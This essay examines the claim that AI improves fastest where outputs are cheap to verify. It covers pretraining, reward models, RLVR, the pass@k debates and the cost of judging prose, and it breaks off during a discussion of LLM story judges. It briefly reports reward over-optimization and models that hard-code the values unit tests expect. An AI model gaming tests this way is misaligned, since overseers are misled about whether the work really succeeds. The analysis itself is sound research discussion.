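# Writing, translation, summarization and legal drafting as tests of the claim that AI advances fastest where checking is cheap

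## How language models learn to write

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all work this way, whether they are writing an essay, translating a letter, summarizing a report or drafting a contract.

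Language models have improved faster at some tasks than at others. One common explanation, the verification thesis, is that AI advances fastest where outputs can be checked easily and reliably. Writing is a good test of this thesis because there is plenty of text to learn from, but judging text is slow. The test requires knowing what a model is trained on, which may be other people's text, readers' choices or the results of automatic checks.

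### Pretraining

Developers first train the network to predict the next token in a very large body of web pages, books and code. Given the start of a document, the network assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the training program looks up which token really came next. The penalty, or loss, is −log₂(p), where p is the probability the network gave to that token. The loss is 1 bit for a probability of 0.5, 2 bits for 0.25 and almost 10 bits for one in a thousand. The program then adjusts the network's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make the correct token somewhat more probable, and moves on to the next position.

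A 1,000-token essay supplies about 1,000 training signals, one for each token the model tries to predict. Nobody has to read or grade the essay, because each prediction is checked against the token the author wrote.

The loss is lowest for a network whose probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If a third of the student essays in the data open with a dictionary definition, the best possible predictor gives that opening a probability of about a third at the start of a student essay. Clumsy sentences count as much as graceful ones, so the network also learns the average faults of human writing. Developers can get above the average by choosing better text, and after pretraining they usually train the model further on selected examples of good answers, with the same loss. But the examples still set a rough limit. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI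 Governance Initiative, 2025) says learning is likely to at least slow down near the top of the human range, where a model runs out of better techniques to copy.

### Preference training and the reward model

Everything after pretraining goes by the name of post-training. One form of it, preference training, uses readers' judgments of which of two outputs is better. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the wider field, gives summarization and poetry as typical uses. A model or a person writes two answers to the same prompt, and a reader picks one. From many such choices the developers build a reward model. This is a language model with an altered output layer, so that it returns a single number r for a whole text where it used to return probabilities for the next token. They fit it with a formula from the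 statistics of paired comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If texts A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that a reader picks A is 50%. If A scores one point higher, the chance is 73%, and if it scores three points higher, the chance is 95%. Training raises the score of the chosen text and lowers the score of the rejected text until the predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes, the probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Adding 10 to every score would not change any prediction, so a score of 7 has no meaning by itself. Because the reward model only ranks texts, an essay can rank above the others and still be bad.

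In the last step, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This step may need scores for hundreds of thousands of texts, and readers would be far too slow to provide them, which is why the reward model is needed. The language model therefore learns from a prediction of readers' judgments, including the prediction's errors. Training too hard against the reward model can raise the score while real quality falls, which is called over-optimization. Readers' own judgments are also flawed. Sholto Douglas, who works on reinforcement learning at Anthropic, told Patel in *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?* that people are "quite bad judges of what a better answer is", and gave their bias about length as an example.

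### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program rather than a reader judges the model's output. This requires tasks whose results a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers or code with unit tests (short programs that run the code and compare the result with the expected one). The model attempts each problem several times, the program scores each attempt 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and training makes the successful attempts more likely and the failures less likely.

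GRPO, a widely used version, weights each attempt by its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets a weight of +1.73 and each failure a weight of −0.58. The weight applies to the whole attempt because a pass/fail check doesn't show which step made the difference.

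If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average, so every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, as Cai, Fang and colleagues point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026). The model has to succeed occasionally before this kind of training can start to work.

### What one example is worth

One can compare these signals in bits. The Oxford Martin essay notes that picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, but estimates that a token carries about 3 bits of new information for most of pretraining, because the context makes most tokens fairly predictable. A yes/no result carries at most 1 bit, when both outcomes were equally likely beforehand. A check that the model passes 1% of the time yields about 0.08 bits per attempt.

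| Training | One example | Information | Cost of one more example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining | A 1,000-token essay | About 3,000 bits | Processing text that already exists |
| Preference training | A choice between two essays | At most 1 bit | Several minutes of a reader's time |
| RLVR | One pass/fail attempt | At most 1 bit | Computing time for the attempt and the check |

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* applies this count to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its RLVR run had 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. These provided at most 5.3 million bits. At 3 bits per token, fewer than 2,000 essays of 1,000 tokens contain as much information.

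A preference comparison can provide at most the same amount of information as an RLVR attempt, but it takes a reader's time. If a reader needs five minutes to compare two essays, 5.3 million comparisons would take around 440,000 hours, or more than 200 years of full-time work. A reward model can use far fewer comparisons to score many texts, but it can't add judgments that neither the readers nor its own pretraining supplied.

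Bit counts are upper limits on what a model could learn, and they treat a bit about the wording of a hasty online comment as equal to a bit about whether a proof is correct. The Oxford Martin essay acknowledges this. The blog post *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) uses the same caveat to explain how reinforcement learning can take a model from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance in a few hundred to a few thousand steps, which would seem impossible if all bits were equal. It argues that most of pretraining's bits have little to do with the task, whereas the single bit from a check is entirely about it. The author calls this explanation speculative. He also accepts the other half of the bit-counting argument, that a few relevant bits can adjust a strong model but could never teach one a language from scratch.

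Rewards can improve a model without anyone having shown it how to do better. Douglas gives the example of Go and chess programs, which surpassed human level on the reward signal alone, given that the signal was clean enough. But a reward only helps as far as the score is right. Even unit tests can be gamed, and Douglas describes models that find out which values a test expects and write them straight into the code. He says there is no comparable test for a great essay.

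### Does RLVR add ability or reliability?

The Go programs suggest that easy checks can create new ability. Researchers disagree about whether RLVR has done this for language models. Their disagreement mostly concerns a measure called pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model solves a problem 2% of the time, its chance of at least one success in 128 attempts is 1 − 0.98¹²⁸, or about 92%. A large k therefore reveals problems that a model can solve but rarely does.

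Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on mathematics, code and visual reasoning. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models scored higher at k = 1, but the base models caught up and passed them as k grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9% at k = 128. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 while pass@256 fell. The base models also gave high probability to the trained models' solutions, though this check covered only two problems. Yue and colleagues conclude that current RLVR makes a model more reliable at finding solutions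 it could already produce, but narrows the range of problems it can solve. Training on a stronger model's worked solutions raised scores at every k, and they leave open whether much larger RLVR runs would do the same.

Some correct answers may be lucky guesses, since a wrong argument can end in the right number. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an attempt as successful only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. On that measure, a 32-billion-parameter model after RLVR beat its base model at every k up to 1,024. Another language model judged the reasoning, with some manual checks. Yue and colleagues had read the base model's reasoning on the hardest problems it solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and found at least one sound solution for 24 out of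 25. They also saw the same crossover in code, where passing a full set of unit tests by guessing is nearly impossible. Guessing therefore probably explains only part of the effect.

A different objection is that RLVR lowers pass@k for reasons unrelated to learning. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) observes that a problem with one success in eight attempts already has a pass@256 of almost 100%. More training on that problem can't raise the figure, but it concentrates the model on fewer solutions, and rare successes on other problems disappear. Between the 5th and 20th pass through the training set, pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems where no attempt had succeeded, pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above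 the base model's. They score a failure as −1 and don't use GRPO's averaging, so a run of failures can still push the model away from wrong answers. This is good evidence that a fall in pass@256 doesn't by itself prove that the model learned nothing new.

It is less clear what would count as a new ability. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem will fail 256 times in a row about 77% of the time, so a large gain in reliability can look like a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) treats new abilities and gains in reliability as continuous. Making familiar steps more reliable lets a model solve problems that it almost never solved before. If each step of a 20-step argument comes out right 60% of the time, the whole argument succeeds about once in 27,000 attempts. At 95% per step, it succeeds 36% of the time.

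Nobody knows exactly what data a commercial model was pretrained on, but experiments with artificial tasks avoid this problem. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) used small models (100 million parameters) pretrained only on problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. Reinforcement learning never improved pass@128 within that range. It did improve pass@128 on longer problems, provided that the training problems were just beyond the range, at 11 to 14 operations, where the base model still succeeded occasionally. Both camps could therefore be right about their own test problems.

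Researchers still disagree about how much a model must have seen before reinforcement learning. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues first taught a model individual operations on strings of text by next-token prediction. Reinforcement learning on simple combinations of two operations then taught it to combine them, and this skill extended to harder cases. *Select and Improve* (2026), in contrast, found that reinforcement learning lengthened the chains a model could handle only if its supervised training had included some examples of chaining two parts. Qu (2026) offers a way to reconcile these results in *Primitives and Paths*. Three small models that had mastered every separate step could still fail to improve if none of their attempts contained a complete solution, but a modest number of worked combinations was enough to start learning. Cai and colleagues found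 something similar with larger models on competition mathematics. Plain RLVR lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points, while adding a few worked solutions from a teacher model at each round raised it 9.8 points above the base models, so the gain came at least partly from the examples.

On balance, the evidence favours a modest view of RLVR as practised in published experiments. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that the changes inside the models were small, and that artificially strengthening the affected features, many of which concerned formatting, recovered around 80% of the gain. In *OMEGA* (2025), a set of mathematics tests, accuracy on problems that needed a new strategy stayed near zero in most settings. Douglas replies to such results that the published experiments used little computing power for reinforcement learning compared with pretraining.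 Experiments on small open models can't settle whether using more would change the results.

These experiments cover mathematics, code and artificial puzzles, not prose. They repeatedly show that a model must sometimes succeed before rewards can help. That condition is probably easy to meet for ordinary essays and summaries, since pretrained models already write passable ones. It is harder to find a score that reliably identifies the better of two attempts at prose.

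## The verification thesis and what it predicts for text-rich domains

If the verification thesis is right, the lack of a reliable score for prose should hold AI writing back. Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (July 2025), gave the thesis an explicit form. Wei, an AI researcher who has worked at Google, OpenAI and Meta, proposes that the ease of training AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is". He adds that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He lists five criteria for how verifiable a task is:

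- Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- Scalability: many checks can run at the same time.
- Low noise: the result of the check closely tracks real quality.
- Continuous reward: the check ranks solutions by how good they are.

Essays meet few of these criteria, since readers disagree about quality and need minutes to judge each one. But they fit the criterion of continuous reward better than most code does, because a reader can rank ten essays from best to worst, while a unit test only separates working programs from broken ones.

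Wei's explanation is that a fast, accurate check lets developers adjust a model many times, with a lot of information in each adjustment. He compares the effort of checking with the effort of solving. A Sudoku takes a long time to solve and seconds to check, whereas checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Checking every factual claim in an essay may take longer than writing the essay. But once someone has prepared an answer key or a good set of tests, each solution is easy to check.

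The verification thesis concerns checking a model's answers during training. Kim, in *Rethinking Verifiability*, points out that developers can do this for competition problems because they have the correct answers, while a user with a new problem has nothing to compare with. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models checking during use, which costs more when experts are scarcer or mistakes take longer to show. A law firm might leave a good AI draft unused because checking it would take too much of a partner's time, which would limit the draft's usefulness to the firm but not its quality.

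Andrej Karpathy, in *Verifiability* (November 2025), reaches a view close to Wei's by asking which tasks a model can practise. To practise a task, a model must be able to start over, make many attempts efficiently and receive an automatic reward for each one. Otherwise, developers have to hope that skills generalize from other tasks, or use "weaker means like imitation". Karpathy expects verifiable tasks to progress rapidly, possibly past the best experts, while creative and strategic tasks lag. His examples of verifiable tasks include mathematics, code and the time people spend watching videos. Viewing time is easy to measure but isn't the same as quality. Similarly, a model rewarded for the minutes readers spend on a story would learn to hold their attention, whether or not the story was good.

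Douglas applied the idea to literature in May 2025, when he told Patel that a Nobel Prize for AI work was in some respects more likely to come before a Pulitzer-winning AI novel, because scientific work contains more steps that someone can verify. Still, he credited RLHF with giving models some taste. A friend of his at an AI company had tried to teach models to write, but had trouble finding writers whose judgments didn't encourage "slop" (formulaic, low-quality AI output). The effort worked to some degree, partly because the friend reduced the number of people giving feedback.

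### The data account

The data account is the rival claim that capability follows the amount and quality of human examples available for training. Jack Morris defends a broad version in Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI*. He argues that each of four breakthroughs opened a new source of data: labelled images, text from the web, human preferences and, most recently, programs that check answers. The underlying methods were mostly decades old. He also describes researchers who refined an alternative to the transformer, the standard design for language models, for about a year and only matched a transformer trained on the same data. Morris takes this as a hint that a dataset limits what any model can learn from it. One comparison is weak evidence for a general limit, since two designs could perform equally well even if neither had learned everything in the data.

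Morris counts automatic checks as a source of data, so his version of the data explanation is compatible with the verification thesis. The two explanations conflict only if "data" means human examples.

The essay *The Second Half* offers better evidence for the narrower claim. Before large language models, OpenAI tried to turn games, websites and computer use into environments for reinforcement learning. It succeeded at the video game Dota, but never came close to solving web navigation or general computer use, and skills learned in one domain didn't transfer to another. According to the essay, rewards alone weren't enough because the agents lacked the general knowledge that pretraining on text later supplied.

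Some supporters of the data account expected good creative writing early. Alexander Wissner-Gross, in Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms*, suggested that existing algorithms and hardware might produce human-level long-form creative writing within a few years, given the right datasets. Douglas's forecast about the Pulitzer Prize counts against this view, because novels are already plentiful and a better supply of them wouldn't provide a way to score new ones.

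Wei accepts part of the data account. According to *Jason Wei — 3 Key Ideas in AI in 2025*, a summary of his Stanford talk, he expects faster progress where data is abundant, though a single clear metric can let a model generate its own training data. *AI in 2025*, another summary of the talk, also lists data abundance separately from verifiability. The disagreement is therefore about tasks that have abundant data but are hard to verify, or the reverse.

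### The counter-argument

Writing, translation and summarization have plenty of human examples and no cheap, reliable check of overall quality. They seem to provide a simple argument against the verification thesis:

1. If the thesis is true, models are weak at tasks where checking is costly.
2. Checking prose, translations and summaries is costly.
3. Models write, translate and summarize well.
4. Therefore, the thesis is false.

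The conclusion follows from the premises, so a defender of the thesis has to reject one of them. Premise 3 is hard to reject. In a post on benchmarks that appears alongside *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, Wei recalls that language models got good at summarization and translation faster than researchers could develop good tests, so researchers stopped measuring those tasks. However, "well" in the premise has to mean something like the standard of a competent professional, because few people would accept the premise if it meant prize-winning novels.

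The overall quality of a text is hard to check, but particular features are easier. A reader can quickly see whether a summary mentions a given name or whether a contract contains a required clause. But a text can pass many such checks and still be bad, so quick partial checks are not enough on their own to defend the thesis.

Premise 1 is the doubtful one because it turns a claim about how AI improves into a claim about how good AI is today. Level is how good models are now, rate is how fast they are improving, and ceiling is how good a given training method can make them. A model could write well, improve slowly and be close to its ceiling.

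The thesis is false as a claim about models' level of ability. Their present abilities show that pretraining on human text produces competent prose without anyone judging the model's essays. None of the three researchers clearly makes the claim about level. Karpathy explicitly allows for imitation, and Wei's prediction that AI will solve easily verified tasks doesn't imply that it will fail at all the others.

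Pretraining's token-by-token comparison measures how well a model predicts an existing text, not whether a new essay is good, so counting it as an easy check doesn't save the level reading. If it counted as verification of essays, every task with enough written examples would be easy to verify, and the verification thesis would turn into the data account.

If models became good at translation and summarization faster than researchers could build tests for those skills, then progress was fast even though checking was difficult. That history would be hard to reconcile with the claim that easy checking has always produced the fastest progress.

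A more limited claim survives, that once a model has learned most of what human examples can teach it, further progress may be faster where its work is easy to check. This fits the way Wei introduces his law, as important now that reinforcement learning "finally works in a general sense". It also fits Douglas's assessment in 2025 that reinforcement learning had conclusively produced expert-level reliability only in competitive programming and mathematics. Testing the claim would require comparing successive models, because the quality of current AI prose doesn't show how fast it is still improving.

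The counter-argument barely affects the reading of the thesis as a claim about the ceiling on performance. In *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, Wei argues that imitation gets a model started, but that it can surpass its teacher only by learning from its own attempts. One would therefore expect imitation of competent writers to produce competent essays, but not essays better than any in the training data.

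But the limit on imitation is less strict than this suggests, because people can select among a model's outputs. Suppose a model's essays vary in quality exactly as human essays do. On average, the best of n drafts will be better than n/(n+1) of human essays, so a reader who always picks the best of 19 drafts will get, on average, one at about the 95th percentile. Developers can train the model on the chosen drafts, which raises its usual quality, and then repeat the process. If reading a draft takes five minutes, one round with 19 drafts on each of 10,000 topics takes nearly 16,000 hours of reading. Real readers also make mistakes, and choosing gets harder as the drafts become more alike.

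In principle, costly checks can therefore raise the ceiling too. The defensible version of the ceiling reading is that, on the same budget, developers can take a model further beyond its human examples when checks are cheap.

### Can any result refute the thesis?

These distinctions defend the thesis against the counter-argument, but they could also make it unfalsifiable. A defender could attribute any success without easy checking to imitation, and any failure to difficult checking. They could also explain success by generalization, as Karpathy does, since training on mathematics might improve essays as a side effect. When Patel asked Douglas for public evidence that training on mathematics and code carries over to other domains, Douglas's best example was a study in which doctors wrote marking criteria for medical answers and models could apply them. The study shows how to make checking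 easier in a new domain, not that skill carries over from one domain to another.

Researchers can test the thesis if they measure how much effort a check takes and how reliable it is before they see how much a model improves. Otherwise, they can classify any check that leads to progress as easy after the fact.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, provide an example of a prediction that could have failed. They asked why training with a reward model works better than training directly on people's choices, when the reward model learns from the same choices and can't add any information about what people prefer. They trained small models to summarize posts in two ways:

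- In the offline method, they made the preferred summaries in the dataset more likely and the rejected ones less likely.
- In the online method, they first trained a reward model on the same choices. The language model then wrote 25 new summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the researchers trained the language model on the best and the worst.

The online method won by a roughly constant 10 to 12 percentage points across datasets of different sizes, as judged by GPT-4o. Swamy and colleagues suggest that recognizing a good summary is simpler to learn than writing one, and that a reward model which has learned to recognize good summaries narrows the search for a good way to write them. In support, they found that a reward model much smaller than the writing model picked out good summaries almost as well as one of equal size.

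If this explanation is right, the online method's advantage should disappear when judging is no simpler than writing. Two experiments tested this. In the first, summaries were only two words long, and the online method gained about 1 percentage point at best. The second replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a score that roughly counts the words a summary shares, in the same order, with one written by a person. To predict this score, the reward model would in effect need the human summary, and anyone who had that could copy it. The online method brought no gain in this experiment.

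Both tests supported Swamy and colleagues' hypothesis, though only for small models and one kind of task. The hypothesis also concerns how simple a judgment is to learn, which differs from how much effort the judgment takes. A program needs very little computation to calculate ROUGE-L if it has the human summary, but the reward model had to predict the score without seeing that summary. The lack of a gain therefore doesn't show that checks requiring little effort are useless.

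Two kinds of result in prose would count against the verification thesis. The first is sustained improvement beyond the human examples without an easy way to check quality. Suppose expert readers in blind comparisons preferred a model's essays to the best in its training data, and each new model widened the gap. If no automatic score agreed well with those readers, and developers hadn't paid for huge numbers of expert judgments, that would be strong evidence against the ceiling reading.

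It would also count against the thesis if prose didn't improve after developers supplied a reliable check that was easy to run. For this test to be fair, the model must sometimes produce a better text for the check to reward, and the training run must be large enough to make a difference. Someone would also have to establish the check's reliability beforehand by comparing its scores with careful readers' judgments of new texts. If developers met these conditions and the prose still didn't improve, a defender of the thesis couldn't reasonably blame the check.

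### Predictions for data and checking

The accounts make different predictions for different combinations of data and checking. The table uses the surviving version of the verification thesis, which is about how fast AI improves and how far it can improve, and the narrow version of the data account, which is about human examples.

| | Checking is cheap | Checking is costly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Many human examples** | **Coding**<br>Verification thesis: fast progress, possibly beyond the best programmers.<br>Data account: strong performance, with slower progress near the best human code. | **Essays and summaries**<br>Verification thesis: competent work from imitation, then slow progress.<br>Data account: strong performance, with progress similar to coding if the examples are equally good. |
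| **Few human examples** | **Formal proof**<br>Verification thesis: fast progress once the model sometimes succeeds.<br>Data account: weak performance until people write more proofs. | **Literary translation into a language with few books**<br>Verification thesis: slow progress.<br>Data account: weak performance. |

Strong coding models fit both accounts unless they clearly surpass the best human programmers. Weak literary translation into a language with few books would also fit both. Essays and formal proofs are more informative because the accounts make different predictions about them. The current quality of AI essays still can't distinguish the accounts, since both predict that imitation will produce competent prose. Their predictions differ on later progress.

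Real tasks don't always fit into one cell. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) used language models to rate 17,951 job tasks by how feasible it would be to train AI on them with reinforcement learning. The models scored each non-physical task on eight features, including how someone could verify the result and how easily a computer could simulate the setting. Proofreaders and copy markers ranked second among 894 occupations, with a score of 75.5 out of 100, although their work consists entirely of text. The instructions also told the models to take the occupation into account, so drafting correspondence should get different scores for a legal secretary, who often follows templates, and a chief executive, whose letters may carry strategic risks.

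Chief executives and musicians scored low on this index but high on an older measure of exposure to language models. Power plant operators showed the reverse, because their work involves little text but a program can verify its outcomes. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025), which includes data abundance as a factor, places management among the most exposed kinds of work, so the two indexes give conflicting forecasts for managers. Neither forecast isolates the effect of data or checking, since both indexes include other factors, and a language model's rating of a job isn't evidence that AI has improved at it.

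Data and checks can also reinforce each other. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink describe a model by Farboodi and colleagues (2026) in which doing a task produces training data, and the data is more useful when the task is verifiable and gives frequent feedback. On that view, a domain that starts with many examples and is easy to check would pull ahead of the others over time, and it would be hard to tell afterwards whether the examples or the checking had caused the lead.

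### Two confounders

Companies invest more in tasks that people will pay for. If coding models bring in more revenue than essay-writing models, developers will spend more on programmers, training environments and computing power for code. Models would then improve faster at coding even if verification made no difference. Wei's post on benchmarks mentions that OpenAI invested heavily in coding models, and he believes their success drew many more people into the area.

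Easy checking may also speed up progress by attracting investment. Customers can more easily trust a product whose output they can test, so easy checking during use may increase revenue, which then pays for better training. Comparing domains with similar spending but different difficulty of checking would help separate the effect of investment from the direct effect of easy checking. Go is a partial example of the opposite comparison, in which checking is similarly easy but spending differs. Go programs surpassed human players without a large market for their moves, but Go was a prestigious research goal and attracted money and talent for that reason.

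The other confounder is measurement. Progress is most visible where output is easy to check, so prose could be improving as fast as code without anyone being able to show it. Wei supports his law by observing that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that models have so far solved them. He also notes that benchmarks which are hard to verify would struggle to become popular, which weakens his evidence. If nearly all benchmarks are easy to verify, there are few hard-to-verify ones to compare them with, so success on the easy ones can't show that ease of verification caused it.

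Sample size adds to the problem. Suppose two models each answer 1,000 automatically scored questions and get about half of them right. The standard error of the difference between their scores, a measure of how much chance affects it, is about 2.2 percentage points. If readers instead judge only 100 essays from each model as good or bad, it is about 7 points. A true improvement of 8 points would almost always be detected in the first case and usually missed in the second. A flat score from a small panel of readers is therefore weak evidence that writing has stopped improving, though the same noise could just as easily hide a lack of progress.

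## What it costs to judge a text

Prose has a reputation for being hard to verify, but a text has several properties that someone might check, and some are much cheaper to check than others. Consider this paragraph from an imaginary local newspaper:

> Last spring the council closed Mill Lane to cars. According to the council's report, cycling there has doubled since then, and the shops are busier. Other towns should follow, partly because quiet, car-free roads are good for children.

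The table gives rough estimates of what it would take to check each property.

| Property | Question about the paragraph | Who could check it | Time | Likely agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grammar and fluency | Are the sentences correct and easy to read? | A grammar program or any fluent reader | Under a minute | Almost complete |
| Faithfulness to a source | Does the report contain these findings? | Anyone with a copy of the report | 10 minutes | High, except for loose paraphrases |
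| Factual truth | Did cycling really double? | Someone with access to traffic counts | Hours, or weeks for a new count | High once the counts exist |
| Soundness of argument | Did the closure bring in the shoppers, and would it work elsewhere? | Someone trained in statistics or transport planning | An hour | High on plain fallacies, lower on how much they matter |
| Literary merit | Is the last sentence moving or mawkish? | An experienced reader | A minute | Moderate at best |
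| Effect on readers or events | Did the paragraph change anyone's mind, or another town's policy? | Researchers with a survey or an experiment | Weeks to years | High on what happened, low on what caused it |

Verification cost is the time, money and expertise needed for one judgment of stated reliability, so the last two columns both matter. A new traffic count might take weeks, but it would settle the question. A reader can judge the last sentence in a minute, but the next reader may disagree, and the verification cost is high if the judgment has to be repeated dozens of times. Faithfulness is easier to check than truth because the checker needs only the source, though the paragraph could be faithful to a report that is wrong. For translations, automatic metrics do part of the comparison in seconds.

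Fluency is easy to check, although the previous section's argument against the verification thesis assumed that prose is hard to check. Fluent prose is also abundant in training text, so a model's ability to write it is only a weak counterexample to the thesis. It isn't evidence for the thesis either, since fluency comes from pretraining. Rapid progress in sound argument or literary merit would be a better counterexample, because judging those is slow or disputed.

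### How many readers does one judgment take?

Suppose one of two texts really is better, and each reader picks it with some fixed probability. Readers work independently, so one reader's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. If each of three readers is right 90% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.729 and exactly two are right with probability 0.243. The majority is therefore right 97% of the time. Less reliable readers need a much larger panel to reach about 95%:

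| Chance that one reader is right | Readers needed | Total time at 8 minutes each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 3 | 24 minutes |
| 0.75 | 9 | 1 hour 12 minutes |
| 0.6 | About 65 | 8 hours 40 minutes |

The number of readers needed grows roughly with the inverse square of their advantage over a coin toss. At 0.55, where that advantage is half what it is at 0.6, a panel would need about 270 readers and 36 hours.

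Developers don't need this much certainty about every pair, because a reward model can learn from many pairs with one noisy judgment each. But noisier judgments provide less information. A choice by a reader who is right 90% of the time provides at most 0.53 bits about which text is better, and a choice by one who is right 60% of the time provides at most 0.03. Developers would need about 18 times as many choices at 60% accuracy to get the same amount of information.

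Researchers can use how often readers agree about literary merit to estimate how often they are right, which can't be observed directly. If two readers independently pick the better of two texts, and each is right with probability p, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². This is 82% for p = 0.9, about 63% for p = 0.75 and only 52% for p = 0.6. So even if two readers agree on barely more than half of the pairs, there may still be a right answer, but finding it would take a lot of reading.

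### Shared bias

The calculation depends on the readers' mistakes being independent. Suppose instead that all readers are drawn to longer texts, and that the better text is the shorter one in 30% of pairs. In those pairs each reader picks the better text only 40% of the time, compared with 75% in the rest. A single reader is then right about 65% of the time and a majority of nine readers about 75%, but a majority of 65 readers is right only about 71% of the time. As panels grow larger still, their accuracy approaches 70%, because they almost always choose the longer text, which is the better one in 70% of pairs.

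Adding readers to a panel reduces noise but not the bias they share, so a large panel's average verdict can be very stable even if it is wrong. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) lists an experiment in which 66 people rated how sarcastic synthetic speech sounded. A single person's ratings had a reliability of 0.15, where 1 would be perfect, but the average over all 66 people reached 0.92, which means another panel of the same kind would give nearly the same averages. The averages would be just as stable if the whole panel had mistaken a flat voice for sarcasm.

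A reward model can likewise average out random mistakes across thousands of comparisons, but not a preference for length that its readers share.

### Fourteen tests of creativity

Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2023), in *Art or Artifice?*, measured how much experts agree when they judge short stories. They asked eight writers and teachers of writing what makes fiction creative, and condensed the 126 answers into 14 yes/no tests. The tests include whether the ending feels natural and earned, whether the story is free of clichés, and whether it has a subtext. Ten other experts, including university teachers, literary agents and trained writers, then applied the tests to 48 stories. Twelve came from *The New Yorker*, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 wrote the other 36 from one-sentence summaries of the same plots, at similar lengths. Three experts judged each story without knowing who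 wrote it.

Chakrabarty and colleagues report agreement as kappa, which corrects for luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 if judges agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 if they always agree. It averaged 0.41 across the 14 tests, and ranged from 0.27 for coherence to 0.66 for both subtext and originality of theme. Given how often stories passed each test, that average means two experts gave the same answer about 73% of the time, compared with about 55% by chance. The experts agreed more on the total number of tests a story passed, with a correlation of 0.69.

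The correlation probably overstates how well experts could rank stories of similar quality. *New Yorker* stories passed 84.7% of the tests on average, while the three models' stories passed between 8.7% and 30%. Two experts who could only tell the magazine's stories from the models' would still have produced totals that correlated well with each other. Training usually requires a harder judgment, between two drafts by the same model.

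These pass rates also show that fluent writing can fall far short of literary merit. The experts who explained how they had recognized the AI stories complained of meaningless metaphors, drawn-out endings and dialogue without subtext, but didn't mention bad grammar.

An expert took about 30 minutes to judge each story, at a cost of $20 per story. The RLVR run of DeepSeek-R1-Zero described earlier scored about 5.3 million attempts, and having an expert judge that many stories once each would cost about $106 million. If a language model could apply the tests as well as the experts, the cost would fall to a few cents per story.

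Later accounts of the experiment disagree about whether language models could apply the tests. In *why LLMs are bad writers but good editors*, the journalist Jasmine Sun (2026) writes that "both human expert and LLM judges achieved high levels of consensus" with the tests. She concludes that a language model can already evaluate stories, even if it can't yet write a good one. *Fabula* (Mirowski, Wedin and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a writing tool from Google DeepMind, cites the experiment as showing that language models couldn't apply the tests as of late 2023.

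The original paper, by Chakrabarty and colleagues, supports Mirowski and colleagues. It had the same three models apply the tests and compared their answers with those of the majority of the experts. Average kappa was 0.02 for GPT-3.5, 0.04 for GPT-4 and −0.01 for Claude, so the models agreed with the experts no more than chance would predict. GPT-4's best result on any single test was 0.31. The experiment can't show what newer models can do. Sun is right that the human experts reached substantial agreement, at least on the totals. She also found Claude useful as an editor after giving it her own criteria and past writing, but commenting usefully on a draft is different from reliably judging which of two drafts is better.

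### LLM judges in 2025 and 2026

Newer judges do better than chance, although the tests differ. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) uses 2,480 pairs of Reddit stories for which people's preferences were known. The best general-purpose judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, picked the preferred story 73% of the time, and reward models trained on similar pairs reached 78%. An accuracy of 73% is equivalent to a kappa of 0.46 if guessing gets half the pairs right.

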